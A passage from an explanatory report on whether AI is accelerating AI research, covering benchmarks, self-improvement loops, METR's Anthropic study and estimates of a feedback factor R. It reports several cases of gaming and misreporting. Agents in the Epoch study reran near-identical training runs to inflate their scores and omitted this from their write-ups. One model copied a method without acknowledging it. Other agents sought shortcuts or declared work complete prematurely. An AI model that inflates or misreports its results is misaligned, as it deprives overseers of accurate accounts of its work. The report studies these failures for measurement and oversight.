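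Comparing new models with older ones, instead of with no AI, would also make recruitment easier, because researchers who refuse to work without AI may accept a model that is a few months old for a few weeks. METR's suggestions for its own trials would help too, including shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and tasks that the experimenters choose in advance. Assigning models to whole teams instead of single tasks would solve the problem of timing people who run several agents at once, but it would require more participants.

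The two models should not be too close in capability. If they are one point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a gain of 9 per cent from one of 15 per cent. METR's follow-up trial could not have done that even with more than 800 tasks, and research results vary more than the time it takes to fix a bug. If the models are five points apart, the same rates imply gains of 54 and 116 per cent, which are much easier to distinguish. But if the gap is too large, the result will again be an average over a long stretch of progress.

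A short trial can still underestimate the response, because teams may need months to learn what a new model is good for. The teams with the older model would also be using software that the newer one had already improved, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller. A company could reduce both errors by repeating the trial with each major release and giving every team time to practise first.

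## How well do AI systems do research on their own in tests?

A trial comparing better models with slightly worse ones has to take place inside a company, using its staff and chips. Outsiders can still give an AI agent a research problem and a fixed budget, let it work without human help, and publish what it does. These tests cover two parts of the loop without company data: how much research a model can do alone, and how much of its work holds up when checked. In 2026, agents usually did well when software could score every attempt and poorly when they had to judge for themselves what was worth trying.

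### Forty-five small research problems

In December 2026 the data-labelling company Scale AI released RSI Bench, a benchmark that covers most stages of building a language model. Its 45 tasks span ten areas, from choosing training data to making models cheaper to run (Yi and Gosai, 2026, *Introducing RSI Bench*). An agent starts with code, data and a method that already works, and has at most 12 hours on one H100 chip (or the equivalent) to improve on it. It can check its progress as often as it likes, but its score comes from a hidden test. The score is the share of the gap between the starting method and a perfect result that the agent closes. For example, an agent that raises the share of problems solved from 11 to 74 per cent has closed 71 per cent of the gap.

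The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 per cent of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4 per cent. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent. Agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. Scores are rising quickly, though. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 24.9 per cent.

These scores compare agents with perfection, which is often unattainable, rather than with human researchers. The pretraining result is especially hard to interpret. A language model's loss, its error in predicting text, can never reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. If a task counts zero loss as perfect, an agent that cuts the loss by 6 per cent scores only 6. But if doubling the training compute would cut the loss by 3 per cent, the agent's method reduces the loss about as much as quadrupling the compute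 would. That fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would be a major discovery.

Small budgets also favour ideas that work in small runs. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which gives agents four hours on one chip to improve a training algorithm, found that changes to how a model learns scored, on average, about 1.8 times as high as changes to the settings of a run. Neither benchmark can show whether such changes would help a large model. OpenRSI, a research community with university partners, plans a pretraining test that will use about 18,000 H100-hours per run.

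### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether agents could match SDPO, a recent human-invented technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one, using 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

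On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time it achieved 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's gain was 2 per cent, according to Owen's full report (2026), and its technique did not really work.

Both models reported more than they had achieved. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate their scores. If luck typically shifts a result by one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A laboratory that relied on such agents would have to recheck everything, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

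Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an unacknowledged partial copy of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing the method after several failed experiments. Coming up with the idea was therefore not the only obstacle.

### Questions without a score

Much AI research has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to review the agents' work. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web, where the answers had not yet appeared.

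The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the ones the authors had taken, but abandoned them after trying them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. When their own AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on.

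The agents also managed their resources badly. According to R&D World, the two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours early, just after its AI reviewer had again recommended rejection. A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software used the whole budget, but nearly all the other failures recurred.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. In their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. They also disagree with each other about whether the agents lacked creativity or stuck to early conclusions. Better scaffolds might fix the second problem without changing the model.

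*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests research judgment more directly by having a model pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance (50 per cent), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below it. With 92 pairs the standard error is about five percentage points, so Astra's score does not mean that judgment has got worse. But the rerun gives no sign that judgment is improving along with coding.

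METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

### Longer tasks and larger budgets

Progress has been very fast on tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR needed the new set because its older one gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

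A model with a 27-hour horizon cannot do half of everything that takes a researcher 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, so they need longer than someone who knows the project. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

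METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler reanalysed the earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times were systematically wrong. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work.

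Models may be improving at an uneven rate even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

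Time horizons also leave out what the agent costs to run. In one of METR's *Notes*, from July 2026, Cunningham surveys ways to compare agents with people as spending rises. One could define an expenditure horizon as the budget up to which an agent gets more done than people would with the same money. Suppose an agent with $1,000 to spend improves the training of a small model by 8 per cent and a person with the same budget improves it by 6 per cent, but with $10,000 the agent achieves 9 per cent and the person 12 per cent. The agent's expenditure horizon would then lie between $1,000 and $10,000. A rising horizon would show agents taking over larger research projects.

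Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows how agents' results in small-model training improve over time. It counts training steps, whereas the speedrun described earlier counts minutes. The agents start from a method that needs 3,290 steps, and the best human result is a claimed record of 2,600. Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps after one day, closing 41 per cent of the gap to that record. It took almost eight more days to close another 41 per cent, about an eighth of its first-day pace. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36 per cent of the gap in six days. Such a slowdown might mean that the agents had run out of ideas, or only that the remaining improvements were harder to find.

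### Agents that improve themselves

Several groups have built small closed loops in which an agent changes part of itself, keeps the changes that pass a check, and lets the new version make the next change. Most of these loops change only the scaffold, not the underlying model. The results below come from Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, and the essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, which describes the experiment with Kimi K3, an open-weight model.

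| Loop | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE² | A research agent's search strategy, memory and handling of context | Seven successive improvements in eight days |
| ELITE | A coding agent's program | From 60.0 to 85.6 per cent on a programming benchmark |
| Kimi K3 | Retries, loop detection and process handling | From 69 to 79 of 89 tasks in 17 hours, for about $50 |
| Self-Rewriting | The weights of a model with 27 billion parameters | 6.6 points on unseen mathematics problems, with gains in eight successive rounds |

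None of these results shows that the improved system found its next improvement faster. AIDE² comes closest to self-sustaining research because it improves a research agent. Its final version matched or beat an agent that engineers had tuned by hand, including on kinds of task that the improvement loop had not used. But the total of seven improvements does not show whether the later ones came faster. Self-Rewriting reported gains over eight rounds, but they may have shrunk each time, and smaller models either did not benefit or made themselves worse.

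Benchmarks with a maximum score make it harder to tell how good an agent has become at improving itself. The Kimi K3 agent began with 20 unsolved tasks and solved 10 of them. Solving the other 10 would give it a perfect score, which could not rise any further even if the agent became better at improving itself.

A loop can also become faster for reasons unrelated to feedback. ELITE scored slightly lower than two earlier methods but took about a ninth as long as one and a third as long as the other. People designed the faster procedure, so the time saved came from ordinary human progress.

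Checking could also limit the loops. Huxiu cites a study in which checking accounted for 75 to 94 per cent of the cost of self-improvement. If checking stays as expensive as before, an agent that proposes changes for free would cut the cost of each round by at most 25 per cent at the lower figure and 6 per cent at the higher one.

### Can volume replace judgment?

Agents have two advantages on tasks whose results can be checked. Developers can train them on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which needs a clear signal of success, and agents can try something, read the score and try again while working. They have neither advantage when choosing a research direction, where success may take months to become clear.

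Kirgis and colleagues think judgment may be a bottleneck for the whole loop. They expect quick progress on things like efficiency, where a number shows whether a change worked, but doubt that this would lead to broad self-improvement. If other bottlenecks remain, Amdahl's law would limit the gain.

Other evidence suggests that agents can make up for poor judgment by testing more ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that turns a model's ideas into code, runs many experiments in parallel and uses the results to choose what to try next. The system found a post-training method that scored 69.4 per cent, against 48.0 per cent for a standard one. Better models may also bring better ideas. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that, in a contest to train a small image classifier quickly, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened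 the training schedule, while Fable could add new ideas to a stronger starting solution. Import AI (2026) argues that coding ability alone already automates a major part of AI research.

The TASTE scores show that running more experiments makes up for weaker judgement more easily when good ideas are common. Suppose that one proposal in each pair would work and the other would not. A judge who is right 77 per cent of the time finds 77 good ideas in 100 experiments, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time finds 60, so the weaker judge can catch up by running 28 per cent more experiments. But if only one idea in 16 is good, and the judge picks it by comparing ideas in four knockout rounds, the better judge finds it 35 per cent of the time and the weaker one 13 per cent. The weaker judge then needs 2.7 times as many experiments.

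An AI system can make up for weak judgment by running many experiments if each takes an hour, but not if each takes a three-month training run. This approach therefore works where small, quick experiments predict what will work at full size. In the Anthropic supervision project mentioned earlier, each fine-tuning run took less than two hours, but the result did not transfer cleanly to larger models. Judgment matters more as experiments require more time and computing power, and it may matter a great deal if the best remaining ideas work only at scale.

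### From test scores to a reproduction factor

Scores in these tests can't be converted directly into R. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. A test of agents working alone mainly covers the first, in which a more capable model leads to more research labour. A score also describes a single moment, as does the share of work done by models, while R depends on what changes when the models improve.

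Comparing two models on the same task is more useful. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If we count the whole speed-up as extra research effort and use the values from the previous section (1 for r, and 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency), R would exceed one only if the two models were less than about 3.8 ECI points apart. This was a pilot with a single, easily scored task, and people still directed the work.

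A test over successive generations could estimate R itself only if it also measured how much harder research gets. Suppose agent 1 finds a better training method, and a laboratory uses it to train agent 2 with the same compute as agent 1. Both agents then get equal budgets to improve the old method and, separately, the new one. The table gives invented results.

| | Improvement to the old method | Improvement to the new method |
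|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10% | 8% |
| Agent 2 | 12% | 9.6% |

Agent 1 improves the old method by 10 per cent and the new one by 8 per cent, so the increase in difficulty is $\ln(10/8)$, or 0.22. Agent 2 improves the old method by 12 per cent, compared with agent 1's 10 per cent, so the strength of the feedback is $\ln(12/10)$, or 0.18. Dividing the feedback by the increase in difficulty gives an R of 0.82. If agent 2 had instead improved the old method by 13 per cent and the new one by 10.4 per cent, R would be 1.18.

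The difference would be hard to see in the loop's ordinary results. Progress per round would change from 10 per cent to 9.6 per cent in the first case and 10.4 per cent in the second. If single runs typically vary by 30 per cent, distinguishing either change from no change would take about 450 runs per agent. At 12 H100-hours each, the 900 runs for both agents would use about 11,000 chip-hours, less than one of OpenRSI's planned pretraining runs. Training the second agent would take far more compute, because a model small enough to train with little compute is probably too weak to do the research.

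## Has progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

METR estimated in November 2026, after examining Anthropic's internal records, that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also thinks that AI now causes most of the acceleration. Neither finding shows that R has reached one, because a laboratory that keeps adding staff and chips can double its pace with a much weaker feedback loop.

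### Eleven weeks inside the company

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team's evidence came from about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The team studied records of unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

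Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times that rate. Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it had publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

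### Fitting a change of slope

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR could date an unreleased model by the day most employees could use it, which puts it on the same timeline as released models. METR then compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025.

The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), in a discussion of METR's graph, gives the later trend as 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15. Anthropic therefore progressed roughly as much in one year as it previously had in two.

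That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimate also depends on its assumptions about task difficulty, especially now that Anthropic's models solve most of the tasks in many of the benchmarks. Suppose one model raises the share of solved tasks from 50 to 55 per cent and a later one raises it from 90 to 95 per cent. If difficulty is spread evenly, the two gains are equal. On a logistic scale, which is common in test scoring and treats the last few tasks as much harder, the later gain counts 3.7 times as much. Under different assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

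When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because the data understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

A one-time jump can also look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. If a laboratory that normally gains 15 points a year gains an extra 14 from one unusually large model, it finishes the year 29 points up, just as if it had nearly doubled its pace. Claude Mythos Preview may have been such a model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of its capability gain, cites leaked information that it belonged to a new tier larger than Opus, and suggests that progress might slow again once training compute returned to its trend.

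Only models that came after the jump can show whether the slope also changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit a single step at Mythos, but argues that the newer internal models rule out that explanation. After redrawing the graph, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. METR itself warns that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it is.

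### Signs outside Anthropic

Time horizons give a similar ratio. They doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues estimate that they have recently doubled every 3.6 months, or 1.9 times as fast. But METR used harder tasks for the recent estimate, and part of the change began when reasoning models arrived.

Public discoveries give less support. METR's August 2026 study of discovery rates covered optimisations, security and mathematics, and found no dramatic acceleration in optimisations. But even a doubling is hard to detect in a short series. If contestants set ten records in one half-year and twenty in the next, the increase is less than two standard errors.

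Growth across the whole industry can speed up even when no single company's growth does. In Todd's example from *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it rose. Progress in the capability of the best models can likewise speed up when one company overtakes another.

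### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check why METR thinks AI is the main cause, or why it saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration in the next twelve months. They can still redraw the AECI graph and argue about its slope, as dprkay did.

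Anthropic, which has all the evidence, wrote to a House of Commons committee on 4 December that it broadly accepts METR's conclusions (White, 2026). White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report and conceded that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

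### What else could have caused it

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It thinks other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The other possible causes are extra staff, more experiment compute, and better data or methods. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

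In a comment on METR's report, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes large-scale reinforcement learning as a rival cause of Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and no one credited coding agents with that. Anthropic's trend did not change until late 2025, so it may reflect the same gain a year later.

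This explanation fits the public data well. OpenAI's faster trend stayed roughly straight after 2024, so a lasting increase in slope doesn't require AI researchers. OpenAI has used coding agents heavily in 2026, and if they were enough to double a laboratory's pace, OpenAI's trend should have steepened again, but nostalgebraist sees only one break for each company. METR's view could still be right if reinforcement learning started Anthropic's acceleration and AI assistance has since kept it going, but the evidence for that is mostly redacted.

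Davidson points out that anyone who doubts AI's role has to explain the faster progress some other way. If staff and experiment compute did not grow faster than before, then the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected. That would be evidence for a higher r, which also strengthens the loop.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' productivity by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the increase at about tenfold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

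1. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. Since the growth of training compute did not speed up, algorithmic efficiency must have grown more than twice as fast as before. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times and, to allow for uncertainty about AI's share, uses 2 to 3.
2. Researchers need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, the uplift must be the square of the speed-up in efficiency growth, or 4 to 9.
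3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months, the uplift must be above 4 to 9, and Cotra's guess is about 10.

The first step holds under the growth rates used earlier. If efficiency normally triples each year and training compute quadruples, the growth rate of efficiency has to rise 3.3-fold to double the total growth rate. If efficiency normally grows tenfold each year, it has to rise 2.6-fold.

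The second step is sensitive to the weight given to labour. If the weight is Redwood's 0.55 instead of 0.5, the required uplift is 3.5 to 7. If it is one third, which is closer to labour's share of laboratories' budgets, the required uplift is 8 to 27. Extra experiment compute would lower all of these figures. For example, a 2.5-fold rise in efficiency growth would require an uplift of 6.3 by Cotra's rule, but only 3.1 if the laboratory also had twice as much experiment compute as its earlier trend implied.

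The third step may understate the requirement. The table gives, for two values of r, the uplift needed to keep efficiency growing at 2.5 times its old rate, which was a tripling each year. The calculation gives labour and compute equal weights, as Cotra does, and ignores any loss from researchers duplicating each other's work.

| Time since AI began to drive the faster pace | Uplift needed if r is 1 | Uplift needed if r is 2 |
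|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 6 |
| 3 months | 14 | 9 |
| 6 months | 33 | 14 |

An uplift of ten is therefore hard to reconcile with an r of 1 unless AI became the main driver of progress very recently. With an r of 2, it is consistent with a few months of AI-driven progress. Alternatively, AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR believes.

Little direct evidence supports a tenfold uplift. Anthropic employees reported an average uplift of about twelvefold from their best internal model in October, but they did so by choosing emoji in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. If they overestimated by the same factor as the programmers in METR's first trial, the true figure would be about eightfold. Kwa used merged code to estimate an uplift of only 2.5-fold for the second quarter. Uplift would have had to quadruple in about five months to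 reach tenfold by October, though Anthropic's internal models did improve during that time.

### What a doubling implies about R

A steady pace makes it possible to estimate R without knowing the uplift. The long-run rule, by which feedback multiplies growth by $1/(1-R)$, holds whenever efficiency grows at a constant rate. It can be turned around:

$$R=1-\frac{g_{\text{out}}}{g}$$

Here $g$ is the actual growth rate of efficiency and $g_{\text{out}}$ is the rate that outside inputs would sustain without AI. If AI had doubled efficiency growth, R would be 0.5.

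However, METR measured growth in capability, much of which comes from training compute. Suppose again that efficiency used to triple each year while training compute quadrupled, and that each doubling of either adds 4.5 points. Capability would have risen by 16 points a year, close to the 15 implied by METR's graph, and compute would have contributed 9 of the 16. For capability to rise 1.9 times as fast with compute growth unchanged, efficiency would have to grow three times as fast.

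The table applies this conversion, which is the reference's own, to each estimate of the speed-up. It assumes that AI caused 80 per cent of the increase in efficiency growth.

| Estimate of the speed-up | Capability growth, relative to before | Efficiency growth, relative to before | R if the new pace is steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, lowest analysis choice | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.38 |
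| dprkay, after a jump at Mythos | 1.63 | 2.4 | 0.47 |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 | 3.0 | 0.54 |
| METR, upper end of the interval | 2.8 | 5.1 | 0.64 |

The central value is almost the same as the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues' September calibration gives for a fourfold uplift. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use threefold efficiency growth and the same number of points per doubling.

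Cotra's tenfold uplift does not raise the calibration either. Anthropic would have gained about 41 AECI points between February 2025 and October 2026, at 16 points a year until the break and 1.9 times that rate afterwards. A tenfold uplift over 41 points is 5.6 per cent per point, less than the calibration's 9 per cent, and gives an R of 0.36 if r is 1. This assumes that a point on Anthropic's index means the same as a point on Epoch's. The 5.6 per cent is also another average over a long period, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that each point must recently have been adding more uplift than the one before. If uplift rose from 2.5 to 10 in the five months to October, the gain was about 11 per cent per point and R was 0.70, before allowing for limited experiment compute.

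The table assumes that METR's trend has been straight since October 2025. While outside inputs are still growing, a steady pace always implies an R below one, so none of the values in the table could have exceeded one, however strong the loop. If the pace is still rising, R is higher. For example, if efficiency growth is now three times its old rate and is doubling every year, the central value becomes about 1.06 (with $\beta$ still at 0.4).

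It is hard to tell a straight line from a gentle curve with only a year of data, so a doubling in the pace of progress that has already finished can look much like the start of self-sustaining acceleration. When Epoch AI tested whether capabilities had accelerated, it compared a constant trend, a trend with one break, and several curves that keep getting steeper. It accepted a break only if the better fit justified the added complexity.

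Compute for experiments might still limit progress. Davidson thinks METR's finding counts against the most extreme view, that more research labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. It does not count against a milder view, that compute stops the acceleration once progress reaches several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

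### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist Ramez Naam had calculated in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but Naam found no sign of runaway acceleration in the data then available. Naam argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, that ideas get harder to find, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

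That corresponds to an R of 0.1 to 0.2, about what the calibration gives for an uplift of 1.4 to 1.55. With an R of 0.2, feedback would eventually make efficiency grow 1.25 times as fast and capability only 1.11 times as fast. METR's lowest later estimate is about that small, but its main estimate is 1.9. Naam's figure is therefore probably too low, unless nostalgebraist is right that most of the acceleration came from something other than AI.

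His conclusion holds even if R is as high as 0.54. The loop would then have to be about twice as strong to sustain itself, instead of five to ten times as strong, and Anthropic's progress would still slow if it stopped adding people and chips.

The best reply to Naam is that R is probably rising, because recent forecasts underestimated AI's contribution. Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's report as showing that AI caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold this year.

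### What the next year would look like

The table shows how Anthropic's index would rise in the year after October 2026 for different values of R. It starts from the central case above, with capability growing by 31 points a year, and uses the same $\beta$ of 0.4. It assumes that outside inputs keep growing as they have.

| R | Points gained in the year | Points per year at the end |
|---|---|---|
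| 0.2 | 27 | 25 |
| 0.54 | 31 | 31 |
| 1.0 | 39 | 49 |
| 1.2 | 46 | 73 |

If AI gave research a single large push but the loop is as weak as Naam estimated, progress would begin to slow within the year. The trend would stay straight at a loop strength of 0.54 and steepen at any higher value, including those between 0.54 and one, because staff and chips are still being added. A steeper trend alone therefore doesn't show that acceleration has become self-sustaining. In this model, the gain would have to reach about 39 points to show that.

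The index alone would probably not settle the question. METR's interval for the past year, 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, corresponds to 24 to 45 points, which covers nearly the whole table. A new tier of larger models could add several points at once, and benchmarks that models have almost solved would make the top of the scale less reliable. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing its yearly growth in research staff and experiment compute, because $g_{\text{out}}$ depends on both.

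A straight trend would also not identify the cause, since OpenAI's trend stayed straight after 2024 without much help from agents. Other companies would provide a better test. If AI assistance is the cause, laboratories that rely on it as heavily as Anthropic should speed up too, including those that already had their gains from reasoning models. Those laboratories should not speed up if the cause was Anthropic's late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning.

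Full automation might arrive before those results do. Lifland and colleagues extended Anthropic's recent trend without further acceleration. On that basis, they expect that by the end of 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Extrapolating from staff members' estimates of how much AI helps them gives a date of mid-2028.

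## Who can measure these quantities, and what should trigger a response?

The leading AI companies hold most of the data needed to estimate R, and they decide which results would require action. Outsiders can test released models and estimate spending, but only a company knows how it divides its research compute or how good its unreleased models are. Several groups have proposed what companies should record. A few companies have set thresholds for research acceleration, and in November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its threshold.

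### What to record, and who has it

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from operational records such as researchers' use of time, and four from organisational data such as headcount and spending. Nine bear on R, and the other five mainly concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research and which actions they may take without human approval. These five affect how urgent a response would be, but they cannot show how strong the loop is. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI took a larger part in major decisions while its work contained more defects.

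They also suggest that companies could start with headcount, compute use and the capital share, which are relatively easy to calculate. Non-profits could estimate headcount and compute use from public sources, and build the software to track researchers' time. Governments could set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive metrics.

Toner and colleagues arrange research skills on a ladder, from engineering up to running experiments, coming up with ideas and setting direction. Evidence about the top rungs may come late, so they suggest timing how long AI takes to climb the lower ones. They rate three indicators as both easy to collect and especially valuable: success at long tasks, direct measurements of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. Researchers' impressions deserve less weight than they give them, because programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their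 own speed.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on the least known terms in R. They most want figures for spending on research inference compute and results from trials that compare successive models. The UK's AISI warns that AI progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards, and that each generation of AI will shape the next more strongly as it does more of the work. Governments would then need to know how much of the research people still direct, whatever the value of R.

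The table matches the main proposals to the terms of R. An indicator leads if it can change before research speeds up.

| Indicator | Link to R | Who holds the data | Leads or lags | Main way to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of autonomous research | Early sign of a rise in $\varepsilon_{E,C}$ | Anyone with access to the model | Leads | Test tasks are easier to score than real research |
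| Trials of a new model against an older one | $\varepsilon_{E,C}$ | Mostly companies | Leads | The chosen tasks may suit the new model |
| Staff surveys of uplift | $\varepsilon_{E,C}$, roughly | Companies | Moves with research speed | People overestimate their gains |
| Research inference compute as a share of research spending | $\varepsilon_{E,C}$ and r | Companies | Leads slightly | Idle or wasteful agents raise it |
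| Growth of research staff and experiment compute | r, and the pace without AI | Companies; outsiders have rough estimates | Leads slightly | It leaves out ideas from other laboratories |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | r | Companies; outsiders have rough estimates | Lags | Bought data can look like better methods |
| Adoption of AI-made changes, and their defects | Operational closure | Companies | Lags | Lax review hides defects |
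| Time from an improvement to its use by researchers | How fast R takes effect | Companies | Leads | Small updates can look like full cycles |
| Trend in a capability index | Combined result of the loop and outside inputs | Companies, for unreleased models | Lags | One large model can look like a new trend |

To calculate R, an auditor would need figures for effort, efficiency and uplift from the same company over the same period, because no single row gives R. No company has published such a set.

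### Anthropic's threshold

The most detailed public threshold is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework whose current version took effect on 8 July. A company's models can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

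- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as in its best earlier stretch of at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- The automation of research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

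In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of progress, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple in a year, so effective compute grew ninefold. Doubling that pace means making two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, or three years' progress at its old rate. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

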